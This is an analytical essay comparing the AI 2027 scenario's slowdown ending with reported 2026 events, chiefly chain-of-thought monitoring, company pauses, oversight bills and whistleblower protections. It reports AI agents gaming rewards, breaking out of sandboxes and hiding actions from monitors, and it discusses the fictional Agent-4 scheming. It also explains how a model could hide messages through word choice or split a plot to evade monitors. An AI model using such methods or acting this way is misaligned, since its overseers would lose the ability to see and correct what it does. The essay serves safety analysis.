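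That is close to the compromise OpenBrain's chief executive proposes, and it supports Harms's prediction about better oversight. The companies may still have chosen well. Anthropic attributed the break-ins to motivated reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. It also thought badly built tests had contributed, and it had told Claude there was no internet access when there was. Better containment and training may be the right remedy for an AI that causes damage while trying to finish a task, but they are a much worse remedy for one that is patiently hiding its aims.

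Harms's prediction that leaders will ignore the alarms was less accurate. Anthropic took several steps without a scandal forcing it to. In February 2026, months before the break-ins, it threw away three days of training on its model Mythos Preview because the model was gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models train on, for about a month. It flagged problems in over 10% of the environments in use and put those back only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

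The same post also contains an example of what Harms fears. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In a separate assessment of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

OpenAI now treats doubtful alarms more strictly than OpenBrain does. If its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. When OpenBrain's probes raise alarms, it keeps working because the alarms might be false. But OpenAI's rule covers one activity at a time, and a company loses far less by pausing a single run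 than by giving up its best model during a race.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a commercial sacrifice, but withholding a release would not have reduced the danger from Agent-4, which OpenBrain uses only for its own research.

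### Pressure to keep going

The argument that a slowdown would hand the lead to a rival has already changed one company's policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent would probably not count as significant.

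Anthropic's pauses that summer show that the new policy did not rule out shorter interruptions. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly wrote on X that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to the forum thread *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. Neither company has shown that it would give up months of progress on its own.

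Many of their employees want governments to make coordination possible. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand AI workers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Choussat and Khoja, 2026, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*). OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed its message. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, shows that support spanned competing companies.

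The story's warning looks unusually isolated next to the real letter. It comes from a handful of researchers inside a secret project, whereas the letter came openly from over a thousand people, with their employers' support. But the letter asks for tools that would make a slowdown possible later, while the memo asks OpenBrain to stop using its best model immediately, which is much harder to agree to.

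After OpenAI's September pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", the Los Angeles Times reported. He said those who wanted to stop American progress did so "because we're leading China by a lot". In AI 2027, OpenBrain's executives argue against a slowdown because their lead is small. A large lead should make it easier to pause, but Trump treated it as another reason to continue. If leaders can use either a small lead or a large one as an argument against slowing down, news about the size of the lead is unlikely to change their minds.

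Trump had agreed with Xi a few days earlier to share information on AI dangers, and on 29 September he and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. Neither step resembles the Oversight Committee, which can decide whether OpenBrain keeps using a particular model. In 2026, the companies decided for themselves when to pause and resume.

They also decided when to tell the public. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that training restarted 11 days after the pause began. Counting back from 1 October, the pause began on about 20 September, five days before it was announced. OpenAI did not give its account of the restart until 23 October.

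### What followed the pauses

Before it restarted, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. This test is more demanding than OpenBrain's honeypots because the agents were trying to get out. However, it measures what agents can do when told to escape, and provides little evidence of what they would attempt unprompted.

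Outside reviewers found other problems. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times noted that they had not verified the fixes. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

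In one exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. The poll cannot be compared directly with the story's 20%, which counts only people who named AI as the most important problem. Many of the voters polled may also have cared more about electricity bills than about rogue agents. Still, public opinion shifted earlier than one would expect from Harms's argument.

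The elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for hearings and investigations, and Senator Ed Markey joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue. A cross-party group in the House also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. In *AI 2027*, too, Congress issues the subpoenas, and the opposition party is the most eager to stop AI.

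Several bills would give the government powers that it lacks in the story:

- The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.
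- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public.

The FRONTIER Act fits Agent-4 best because it covers internal use. But an official who had only the memo would struggle to call the risk imminent, and the Kill Switch Act's shutdown power would come too late, because Agent-4 has caused no catastrophe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing another power to block unsafe models in September, in a draft that would also override state AI laws. *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a further proposal from three Democratic senators.

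By early December none of the three bills was law, and Crowell & Moring considered their prospects uncertain because Republicans still held the White House. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without its Republican co-author. Kokotajlo and Lifland's assumption that Congress will be too slow and too divided has held so far, but the new Congress has most of 2027 to act.

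### Whether the law would protect the whistleblower

Kokotajlo has faced pressure as an insider himself. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recount that in 2024 he risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. He and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". One of their complaints was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

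OpenBrain's researchers would have the same problem, since using a model that might be scheming breaks no obvious law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly solves this by protecting certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if their company has done nothing illegal. They may report it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act.

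SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. OpenBrain's alignment researchers would probably qualify, but an engineer from another team who saw the memo might not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group and weakened the safeguards that critics had wanted. The law also doesn't protect leaks to newspapers.

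European law protects people who go to the press more than American law does. The EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to anyone who reports a breach of the Act, and the directive can protect a public disclosure when the public is in imminent danger. However, the whistleblower would have to point to a breach, and there may not be one, because OpenBrain works in San Francisco and has not deployed its best models in the EU.

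A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would suit the memo better. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 to protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. According to the Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would cover a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the company had failed in this way, so circumstantial evidence could be enough. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. It too would protect reports to the government and within the company, but not leaks to the press.

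Formal protection may not be enough to persuade someone to come forward. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company said her objections had nothing to do with her departure and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can rarely prove retaliation in such a case. OpenBrain's staff face a further danger because they hold security clearances. If the memo contained classified information, giving it to a newspaper could be a crime.

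OpenBrain's whistleblower would be safer reporting to the Attorney General or a federal agency. But *AI 2027* lists public pressure as one of the committee's two reasons for slowing down, and a confidential report would create no public pressure unless an official published it.

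## Going back to a model whose reasoning can be read

After shutting down Agent-4, OpenBrain needs another AI to continue its research. The enlarged alignment team explores dozens of ideas in parallel and puts the most resources into making a model think in English, as the models of 2025 did. The resulting model, Safer-1, is still misaligned because OpenBrain trains it in much the same environment as Agent-4, and that environment encourages deception and power-seeking. But people can generally understand its thinking by reading its chain of thought. *AI 2027* describes it as trapped because its overseers would quickly notice any substantial plotting.

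The plan rests on three assumptions:

- Safer-1's written reasoning is faithful enough to give a plot away.
- The reasoning stays faithful as the models become more capable.
- A model that reasons in text is good enough at AI research to be worth using.

By late 2026, the second assumption looks the weakest.

### How OpenBrain builds Safer-1

OpenBrain starts from the pretraining of Agent-2. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Agent-3 and Agent-4 share a later setup and both use neuralese, so Agent-2 is the most recent model OpenBrain can go back to that doesn't use it. Kokotajlo and Lifland specify that Safer-1 has neither neuralese reasoning nor a memory made of vectors.

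Without neuralese, Safer-1 has to do its longer reasoning in writing. A language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, and it can send only the word it has just written from the last layer back to the first. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than the model has layers, the model has to write down intermediate results. For example, a hypothetical model with 100 layers would have to go through them at least ten times to solve a 1,000-step problem, with written text linking each pass to the next. Agent-4 can instead pass vectors from the last layer back to the first without writing anything down.

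OpenBrain also avoids training Safer-1's thoughts to look nice. Suppose a model writes "I'll fake this test result" and then does so. If training penalises that sentence, the model can improve its score either by no longer faking results or by no longer writing the sentence. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that penalising bad thoughts can teach a model to hide its intentions while it keeps misbehaving. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites this result to explain why careless training makes monitoring harder.

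Safer-1 might still hide messages in innocent-looking text, which is known as steganography. If it can choose between "big" and "large" in 100 places, its choices can carry 100 bits, or about 12 letters at 8 bits each. Another copy that knew the code could read the message, while a human would see normal text. OpenBrain therefore adds paraphrasers, which reword the reasoning but keep its meaning. A paraphraser that picks its own synonyms would destroy this message, but not one that depends on meaning, such as which of two examples the model mentions.

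For large tasks, one copy of Safer-1 makes the plan, another explains it and a third carries it out. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't say why, but a planner with a secret aim would have to get its plan past the copy that explains it and to the copy that carries it out, all through text that OpenBrain can read. The arrangement protects less if the copies share the secret aim and recognise the same hints.

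Kokotajlo and Lifland suspect that leaving the chain of thought untrained won't be enough once AIs become superhuman at AI research. They expect researchers to have developed, or at least explored, stronger techniques by 2027. In his essay for MIRI, Max Harms approves of removing neuralese, adding paraphrasers and not training the chain of thought directly. But he warns that OpenBrain still puts pressure on the chain of thought if it selects hard for models that seem safe, which matters most when the team uses those thoughts to choose a training method for Safer-2.

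### What Safer-1 costs

Safer-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 20 times faster than normal, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. In one month, OpenBrain makes 20 months of ordinary progress instead of the almost six years it would have made with Agent-4.

The loss looks smaller next to OpenBrain's earlier models. Agent-3 gave a multiplier of 10 in June 2027, and OpenBrain had reached 25 by August, so Safer-1 takes the company back to roughly where it was in the summer. That is surprisingly good for a model built on Agent-2's pretraining, since Agent-2 gave only about 3 in January. For Safer-1 to perform this well, most of what OpenBrain has learned since January must carry over to a model without neuralese.

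Safer-2 recovers the rest of the lost capability by January 2028 with an architecture like Safer-1's. In effect, *AI 2027* assumes that neuralese puts a model about three months ahead. If the lead is much larger, Safer-1 would be weaker than in the story and OpenBrain would take longer to catch up with its earlier work.

### Why Agent-4 helps to build its replacement

OpenBrain enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that AI research now moves so fast that humans have little chance of keeping up without help, and OpenBrain thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control. In the main text, however, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models such as Agent-3 to continue the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't specify in the footnote whether Agent-4 helps before the shutdown or whether OpenBrain brings it back under guard.

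In either case, the choice is dangerous, because OpenBrain has just caught Agent-4 plotting to align its successor to itself and now wants Agent-4's help with a different successor. In the race ending, Agent-5 builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign. Agent-4 could similarly help build a paraphraser that leaves one code intact, or supply training data that teaches Safer-1 to leave certain thoughts out of its written reasoning.

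Some features of the plan limit the damage Agent-4 could do. OpenBrain pretrained Agent-2 before Agent-4 existed, so Agent-4 can influence only the later training. OpenBrain can also build its paraphrasers from an older model that it trusts more. Humans can check Safer-1's chain of thought without relying on Agent-4's explanations. However, this check works only if the chain of thought is faithful, and Agent-4 would have reason to sabotage that faithfulness.

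### Whether the text shows the real reasoning

In a report published with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Davies and Bearman describe three ways a chain of thought can mislead readers, each of which needs its own test.

| How the text misleads | How to test for it |
| --- | --- |
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification | Add something to the question that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
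| Writing the text helps the model to compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Change or remove parts of the reasoning, and see whether performance falls as expected |
| The model hides information in its choice of words | Reword the reasoning, and see whether performance falls |

Paraphrasers protect against hidden codes but do little about the other two problems. If Safer-1 makes a decision for a bad reason but writes down a good one, a paraphraser will only reword the good one. *AI 2027* says that OpenBrain also uses techniques to eliminate euphemisms and subtle biases, but it doesn't explain how they work.

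Researchers often test for false justifications by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, an honest account of the reasoning should mention it. Anthropic researchers tested reasoning models this way in 2025 and concluded that the models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reached their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download, and collected 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the answer.

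| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Only in its thinking | 55.4% |
| In both its thinking and its answer | 32.3% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

An overseer who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in about 67% of cases. One who also read the thinking would have missed it in about 12%. This strongly supports OpenBrain's decision to build a model with readable thoughts, though a 12% miss rate is still high if the hidden influence is a plan to take over.

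A long plot would give OpenBrain more than one chance to catch it. If the plot took five steps, and each had an independent 11.8% chance of not showing in the chain of thought, all five would stay hidden only about once in 44,000 attempts. But the steps wouldn't be independent if Safer-1 were hiding them on purpose. The hint experiment measures how often models leave out an influence, which is only weak evidence of how well they could deliberately conceal a plan.

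Readable reasoning can also include steps that the model itself can recognise as illogical. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers in which models took blatantly illogical shortcuts without saying so. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was shown its own work in a separate session, it recognised a clearly illogical step in all 13 questions where humans had confirmed an error. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models know they are being illogical.

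The 13 out of 13 result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because Claude also flagged 40 other questions. Flagging 53 of the 69 questions at random would have caught most of the real errors. The shortcuts are still a problem for OpenBrain, because a reader who assumes that each written step led to the next can misunderstand how the model reached its conclusion. The alignment team would need to check Safer-1's arguments as well as read them.

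### Who reads it all

*AI 2027* emphasises that humans can understand Safer-1 by reading its thoughts, but they could read only a tiny fraction of those thoughts. The scenario doesn't give the number of copies OpenBrain runs, but if it ran Safer-1 as it ran Agent-3 in March, there would be 200,000 copies thinking at 30 times human speed. *AI 2027* puts human thinking speed at 10 words a second, so together the copies would produce 60 million words a second. A person reads about four words a second, so OpenBrain would need about 15 million people reading without a break to read everything.

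AI monitors therefore do nearly all of the reading and pass suspicious passages to humans. OpenBrain can use weaker models for this because Safer-1 writes in English. But a monitor can make mistakes even when the reasoning is perfectly faithful. A model may convince itself that it has permission to do something harmful, and Davies and Bearman warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor even if nobody intended to deceive it.

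In December 2025, OpenAI published a set of evaluations that measure how much reading a model's chain of thought helps a monitor. They compare a monitor that sees only the model's actions with one that sees only its chain of thought and one that sees everything. If the actions-only monitor caught 60 out of 100 harmful runs and the one that sees everything caught 90, access to the thoughts would have helped catch 30 more. OpenAI made the comparison a regular part of its model releases starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Google DeepMind now reports a similar one. Davies and Bearman caution that companies use different tasks and metrics, so outsiders can't rank their models by these results.

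The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that written reasoning can be useful outside a test. Investigators used it to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. So the reasoning was informative enough, but the company failed to have a monitor read it in time. OpenBrain would have to make sure that a monitor reads the reasoning of every copy of Safer-1 in time.

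### Whether the reasoning stays readable as models improve

In July 2025, researchers from several organisations published a joint paper that called the ability to monitor chains of thought a "new and fragile opportunity for AI safety". It is fragile because nobody designed models to show overseers their reasoning. Models write it out because doing so helps them solve problems, and they may stop if another method works better.

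In September 2026, OpenAI said that its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Astra can also complete a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought, and it is better at controlling what it writes in one. The other two leading American developers reported smaller changes, which Davies and Bearman collected:

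| Model | Monitorability | Ability to control its chain of thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Substantially lower than in previous models | Substantially higher than in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Anthropic has raised concerns about its Mythos-class models | Slightly higher than in Mythos Preview, with the best-performing prompt |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | More challenging than in past models, though the thoughts are still legible and informative | No higher than in Gemini 3.1 Pro, after adjusting for length |

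Control matters because, to mislead a monitor, a model has to write misleading thoughts without ruining its own work. A model can have this ability and never use it. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but mainly in tests where they were told to. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Safer-1 is a harder case because OpenBrain already knows it is misaligned and must assume it would use whatever control it had.

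Models can do a growing range of tasks without writing out their reasoning. This is a more direct threat to the idea that Safer-1 is trapped, because a model that can work out a difficult plan silently doesn't expose it. OpenAI has seen no evidence of steganography in Astra's thoughts and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning. That is reassuring for now, since taking over an AI company would take a lot of reasoning. But each more capable model needs little reasoning for more tasks, and a patient schemer could try to divide a large plot into small decisions.

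The language of the thoughts can drift too. Researchers have observed frontier models departing from standard English and using words in ways people find unnatural. In a report on a case of misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the original thoughts. Davies and Bearman presume that readers would otherwise have struggled to follow them. Such drift is easy to notice, and a company can measure it by scoring how easily a person could follow the text, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy). Google DeepMind already reports legibility this way.

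Anthropic's automated audits consistently find some unfaithful thinking, but its internal tests show less of it in more powerful models. This is evidence against the idea that smarter models always reason less faithfully. Knowing which training choices caused the improvement would help OpenBrain.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that OpenAI can depend less and less on reading its models' thoughts to oversee them. One reason he gave is that the models have got better at manipulating how they put those thoughts into words. According to TechRadar, he promised at Astra's launch that OpenAI would not accept a loss of monitoring ability beyond a certain level. "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence," he said.

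OpenBrain acts on a promise like this when it gives up Agent-4 for a weaker model, whereas OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability. OpenBrain's memo explains why good test results are weak evidence about a model that might be scheming, which weakens any defence of the release based on Astra's better overall behaviour in safety tests.

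### Reasoning in vectors at the end of 2026

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain introduces neuralese in March 2027. According to the scenario, no leading company was known to have put the idea into a frontier model at the time of publication, probably because it makes training less efficient. A text model can learn to predict every word of "This is an example" at the same time, because the words before each one are already given. With neuralese, the model has to compute the vector from one word before starting on the next, so training uses chips less efficiently. *AI 2027* predicts that better techniques will make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027. Harms agrees that efficient training would take an algorithmic breakthrough and considers its arrival highly uncertain.

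According to Davies and Bearman, nobody had confirmed as of November 2026 that a frontier model reasons in vectors instead of text. Research models have shown that it is possible, and OpenAI's Astra may have moved partway toward it. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* recounts a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI had built Astra as a "looped transformer", using an approach like one that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

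A looped transformer sends its internal vectors through some of the same layers more than once before it writes the next word. In the example of a problem with 1,000 consecutive steps, looping all 100 layers twice would reduce the minimum from ten passes to five. The model would do more thinking between words but would still need text to connect its longer chains of reasoning, a need that neuralese could remove.

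Experts disagree about how worrying this is. In Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Nightingale, called the lack of insight into Astra's reasoning "an even bigger deal than Hugging Face". OpenAI replied that Astra's thinking had not moved into a hidden layer. It said Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintentional.

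Raschka, who writes about how language models work, considers looping a "tiny architectural tweak". Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model, already uses it, and its developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off, since further passes brought almost no gain and made training much slower and more expensive. If that holds for larger models, looping won't lead to neuralese by itself. Tech Brew also reported that Astra makes only limited use of the technique. On this evidence, neuralese hasn't arrived, but Astra shows that monitoring can become harder before it does.

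OpenBrain could try to keep neuralese and translate it into English. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested something similar on models that reason in vectors. A separate tool turned the vectors into text, and a monitor read the text and tried to tell whether the model had relied on a hint added to each problem.

After training on these translations, monitors did well on mathematics but not on general questions. This is probably because a model that takes its answer to a mathematical problem from a hint leaves a mismatch between its working and its result, while in other subjects the hint may leave no visible trace. Monitors also held up fairly well on unfamiliar mathematical problems but got worse on unfamiliar general questions. Judging whether Agent-4 is loyal is more like answering a general question than solving an equation, so the experiment supports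 OpenBrain's decision to remove neuralese instead of translating it.

*AI 2027* acknowledges that companies might never need to go back to a model with readable reasoning. The first AIs to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English, which would make misalignment much easier to notice and the whole story more optimistic. The scenario also lists ways to lose readable thoughts without neuralese, such as training models to use an efficient artificial language or to write English that looks good to monitors. Astra suggests another, in which a model still writes in English but needs to write less of it.

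### Whether a readable model is strong enough

One critic of the slowdown ending argued in October 2025 that models that think in text are unlikely ever to become superhuman coders. If so, OpenBrain would have to invent a new architecture that was both readable and powerful to build Safer-1, rather than just removing neuralese.

The argument uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half of the time. It proceeds in four steps:

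1. A superhuman coder should be able to complete month-long tasks, or about 160 working hours, 80% of the time. Horizons for 80% success are about a fifth as long as those for 50%, so it needs an ordinary time horizon of 800 hours.
2. Training a model to reason through reinforcement learning can multiply the horizon of the underlying pretrained model by about 20 at most. The pretrained model therefore needs a horizon of 40 hours.
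3. GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, had a horizon of about 30 minutes. Extending the trend to 40 hours takes about 6.6 × 10²⁹ calculations, or 3,300 times as many as the estimate for GPT-4.5.
4. Pretraining on that scale would need about 5,000 trillion word-pieces of text. All the posts on Facebook contain perhaps 140 trillion.

The third step is far too uncertain to support the rest of the argument. Its 95% range for the computing power runs from 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 2.4 × 10³² calculations, a factor of more than 100,000. The critic thinks the supply of text limits efficient pretraining to about 2 × 10²⁷, which is slightly above the bottom of that range, so a readable superhuman coder is possible even on the argument's own numbers. The fourth step also depends on human-written text, but OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on large amounts of text generated by other models.

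Models have since improved faster than the argument suggests. It implies that a pretrained model like GPT-4.5 could reach a time horizon of at most 10 hours (20 times 30 minutes). The best published result at the time was 2 hours and 17 minutes, for GPT-5. METR has since measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March. As far as outsiders know, both models reason in text.

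These results don't refute the argument, because the newer models may be built on larger pretrained models, which would have a higher ceiling. They do show either that reinforcement learning had not run out when the critic thought it was about two-thirds exhausted, or that companies had found other ways to improve readable models. Either explanation makes the slowdown ending's third assumption about readable models more plausible.

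A large gap remains, because a horizon of 800 hours is 50 times as long as one of 16 hours and would take between five and six doublings to reach. At one doubling every four months, the pace since 2024 that *AI 2027* cites, a model would reach 800 hours in early 2028, a few months after OpenBrain trains Safer-1. This date is only a rough guide, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable and *AI 2027* gives a very uncertain estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

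To reach a multiplier of 20, Safer-1 must be good at choosing experiments and learning from them, as well as at coding. In the story, Agent-3 is already a superhuman coder in March 2027, but its multiplier is then only 4. If Safer-1 stalled at Agent-2's multiplier of 3, a month of its work would bring three months of progress instead of 20. OpenBrain could oversee such a model, but DeepCent's models already give a multiplier of 10, so DeepCent would soon pull ahead.

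## Using each model to align the next

OpenBrain can watch Safer-1, but it still doesn't have an AI it can trust. It plans to use Safer-1 to build an aligned model, then have that model help build and check a more capable one, and so on. By April 2028, this process has produced Safer-4, which is vastly smarter than the best humans in every field. Humans can read the thoughts of only Safer-1 and Safer-2, so from Safer-3 onward they depend on Safer-2 being as trustworthy as it seems.

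### The five steps

*AI 2027* divides the strategy into five steps:

| What OpenBrain does | What it assumes | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Puts Safer-1 to work as a misaligned but readable researcher | Safer-1's written thoughts would reveal a plot | Humans, helped by weaker AIs |
| 2. Tries out many training environments and compares the resulting thoughts with the Spec | The thoughts show which goals the model has learned | The alignment team |
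| 3. Trains Safer-2 in a better environment, with the same architecture | Training that produces good thoughts also produces good goals | The alignment team |
| 4. Builds Safer-3, a much smarter model that humans can't read | Safer-2 is aligned and understands Safer-3 | Safer-2, with humans reading the safety case |
| 5. Repeats step 4 with ever more capable models | Each model is aligned and can oversee the next | The previous models, with humans increasingly unable to follow |

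OpenBrain wants Safer-2 to be both aligned and controlled. A controlled model couldn't do serious harm even if it were misaligned. Each protection should keep OpenBrain safe if the other fails. But the team relies on Safer-2's readable thoughts for both, so if those thoughts are misleading, both protections could fail at once.

The better training environment might include the red-teaming and model organisms that OpenBrain used on Agent-4, along with several other techniques:

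- OpenBrain could limit situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is in training. A model that can't tell when it is in training has less opportunity to fake good behaviour.
- In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks a winner. This should reward true claims if a debater can expose the other's lies.
- Relaxed adversarial training prepares a model for situations that are too hard to stage, such as real proof that a takeover would succeed. The model trains on descriptions or approximations of those situations instead.
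- OpenBrain could spend perhaps 40% of its computing budget on alignment training instead of 1%.

The last change may be the largest. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power also rises from 20% to 50% in November, so 40% of OpenBrain's new total would be about 100 times as much as 1% of its old total. Debate is less of a change, because OpenBrain already used it in some of Agent-4's evaluations and Agent-4 became misaligned anyway.

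### Three months from Safer-1 to Safer-2

The alignment team grows from about ten specialists before the vote to several dozen in October and hundreds by January 2028. It finishes Safer-2 about three months after Safer-1, and Safer-4 arrives about three months later.

Many of the people who join must be new to this kind of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that when they wrote the scenario, each leading AI company had between zero and a few dozen people working on how to align superhuman AI. Even with staff from five competitors, OpenBrain would struggle to find hundreds of people with much experience of the problem.

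The larger team brings in many schools of thought, which reduces groupthink. But alignment is not a settled science, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say it has been easy for years to find an expert who will call almost any method safe, especially the expert's own. They make this point about DeepCent, which chooses a quick method that seems right to everyone present. OpenBrain has an important advantage over DeepCent because it can try a method, read the model's thoughts and find out if it failed.

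AIs do most of the intellectual work and all of the coding. According to *AI 2027*, hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do the same work without them. The humans don't fully trust the AIs, so they read experiment reports and safety cases, argue about them and decide what to do next. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, which gives the humans one month to judge what would normally be 20 months of research.

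Alignment research is difficult to hand over to an AI. It is easy to check whether a program runs faster, but it can be hard to tell whether a method has made a model honest or just better at lying. In a note on the race ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that OpenBrain can run experiments quickly but can't trust Agent-3 to distinguish good solutions from ones that only look good. Agent-3 is also worse at alignment research than at making AI more capable, partly because it had little training in alignment. Safer-1 probably has a similar weakness, since its training environment is largely the same as Agent-4's.

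### Methods that only produce good-looking thoughts

In his essay for MIRI, Max Harms objects that selecting hard for models that seem safe is "still an instance of The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tool its developers use to monitor it. OpenBrain doesn't train on Safer-1's thoughts directly, but it keeps or rejects training methods based on whether they produce good or bad thoughts.

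Harms doesn't explain the mechanism. A training method can make a model's thoughts look good either by giving it good goals or by teaching it not to write down its bad ones. If the team judges methods by the thoughts alone, it will keep both kinds.

Suppose the team tries 100 methods and only five of them work. If its check passes all five good methods and 10% of the 95 bad ones, then about 9.5 bad methods pass too. A method that passes has only a 34% chance of working. A stricter check or a second one can improve the odds:

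| How the team checks | Bad methods that pass, out of 95 | Chance that a passing method works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One check that passes 10% of bad methods | 9.5 | 34% |
| One check that passes 2% of bad methods | 1.9 | 72% |
| Two independent checks that each pass 10% | 0.95 | 84% |
| Two related checks, where the second rejects only half of the bad methods that passed the first | 4.75 | 51% |

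Checks on a model are much more useful if they are independent of each other. A second team reading the same thoughts would catch careless reading, but not bad goals that the model never wrote down. Checking the model's internal activity would be more independent, and OpenBrain has good tools for this from Agent-4's interpretability research. The company could also test what the models do in realistic situations where they have a chance to cheat.

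Each time OpenBrain adjusts a failed method and tries again, a passing result becomes less reliable. Suppose it gives every bad method five attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of passing without fixing the underlying problem. About 39 of the 95 bad methods will pass at least once, and the chance that a passing method works falls to 11%. If OpenBrain saves a second, independent check and uses it only once, at the end, that chance rises to 56%. But if it keeps adjusting methods until they pass the second check too, it gradually loses this benefit.

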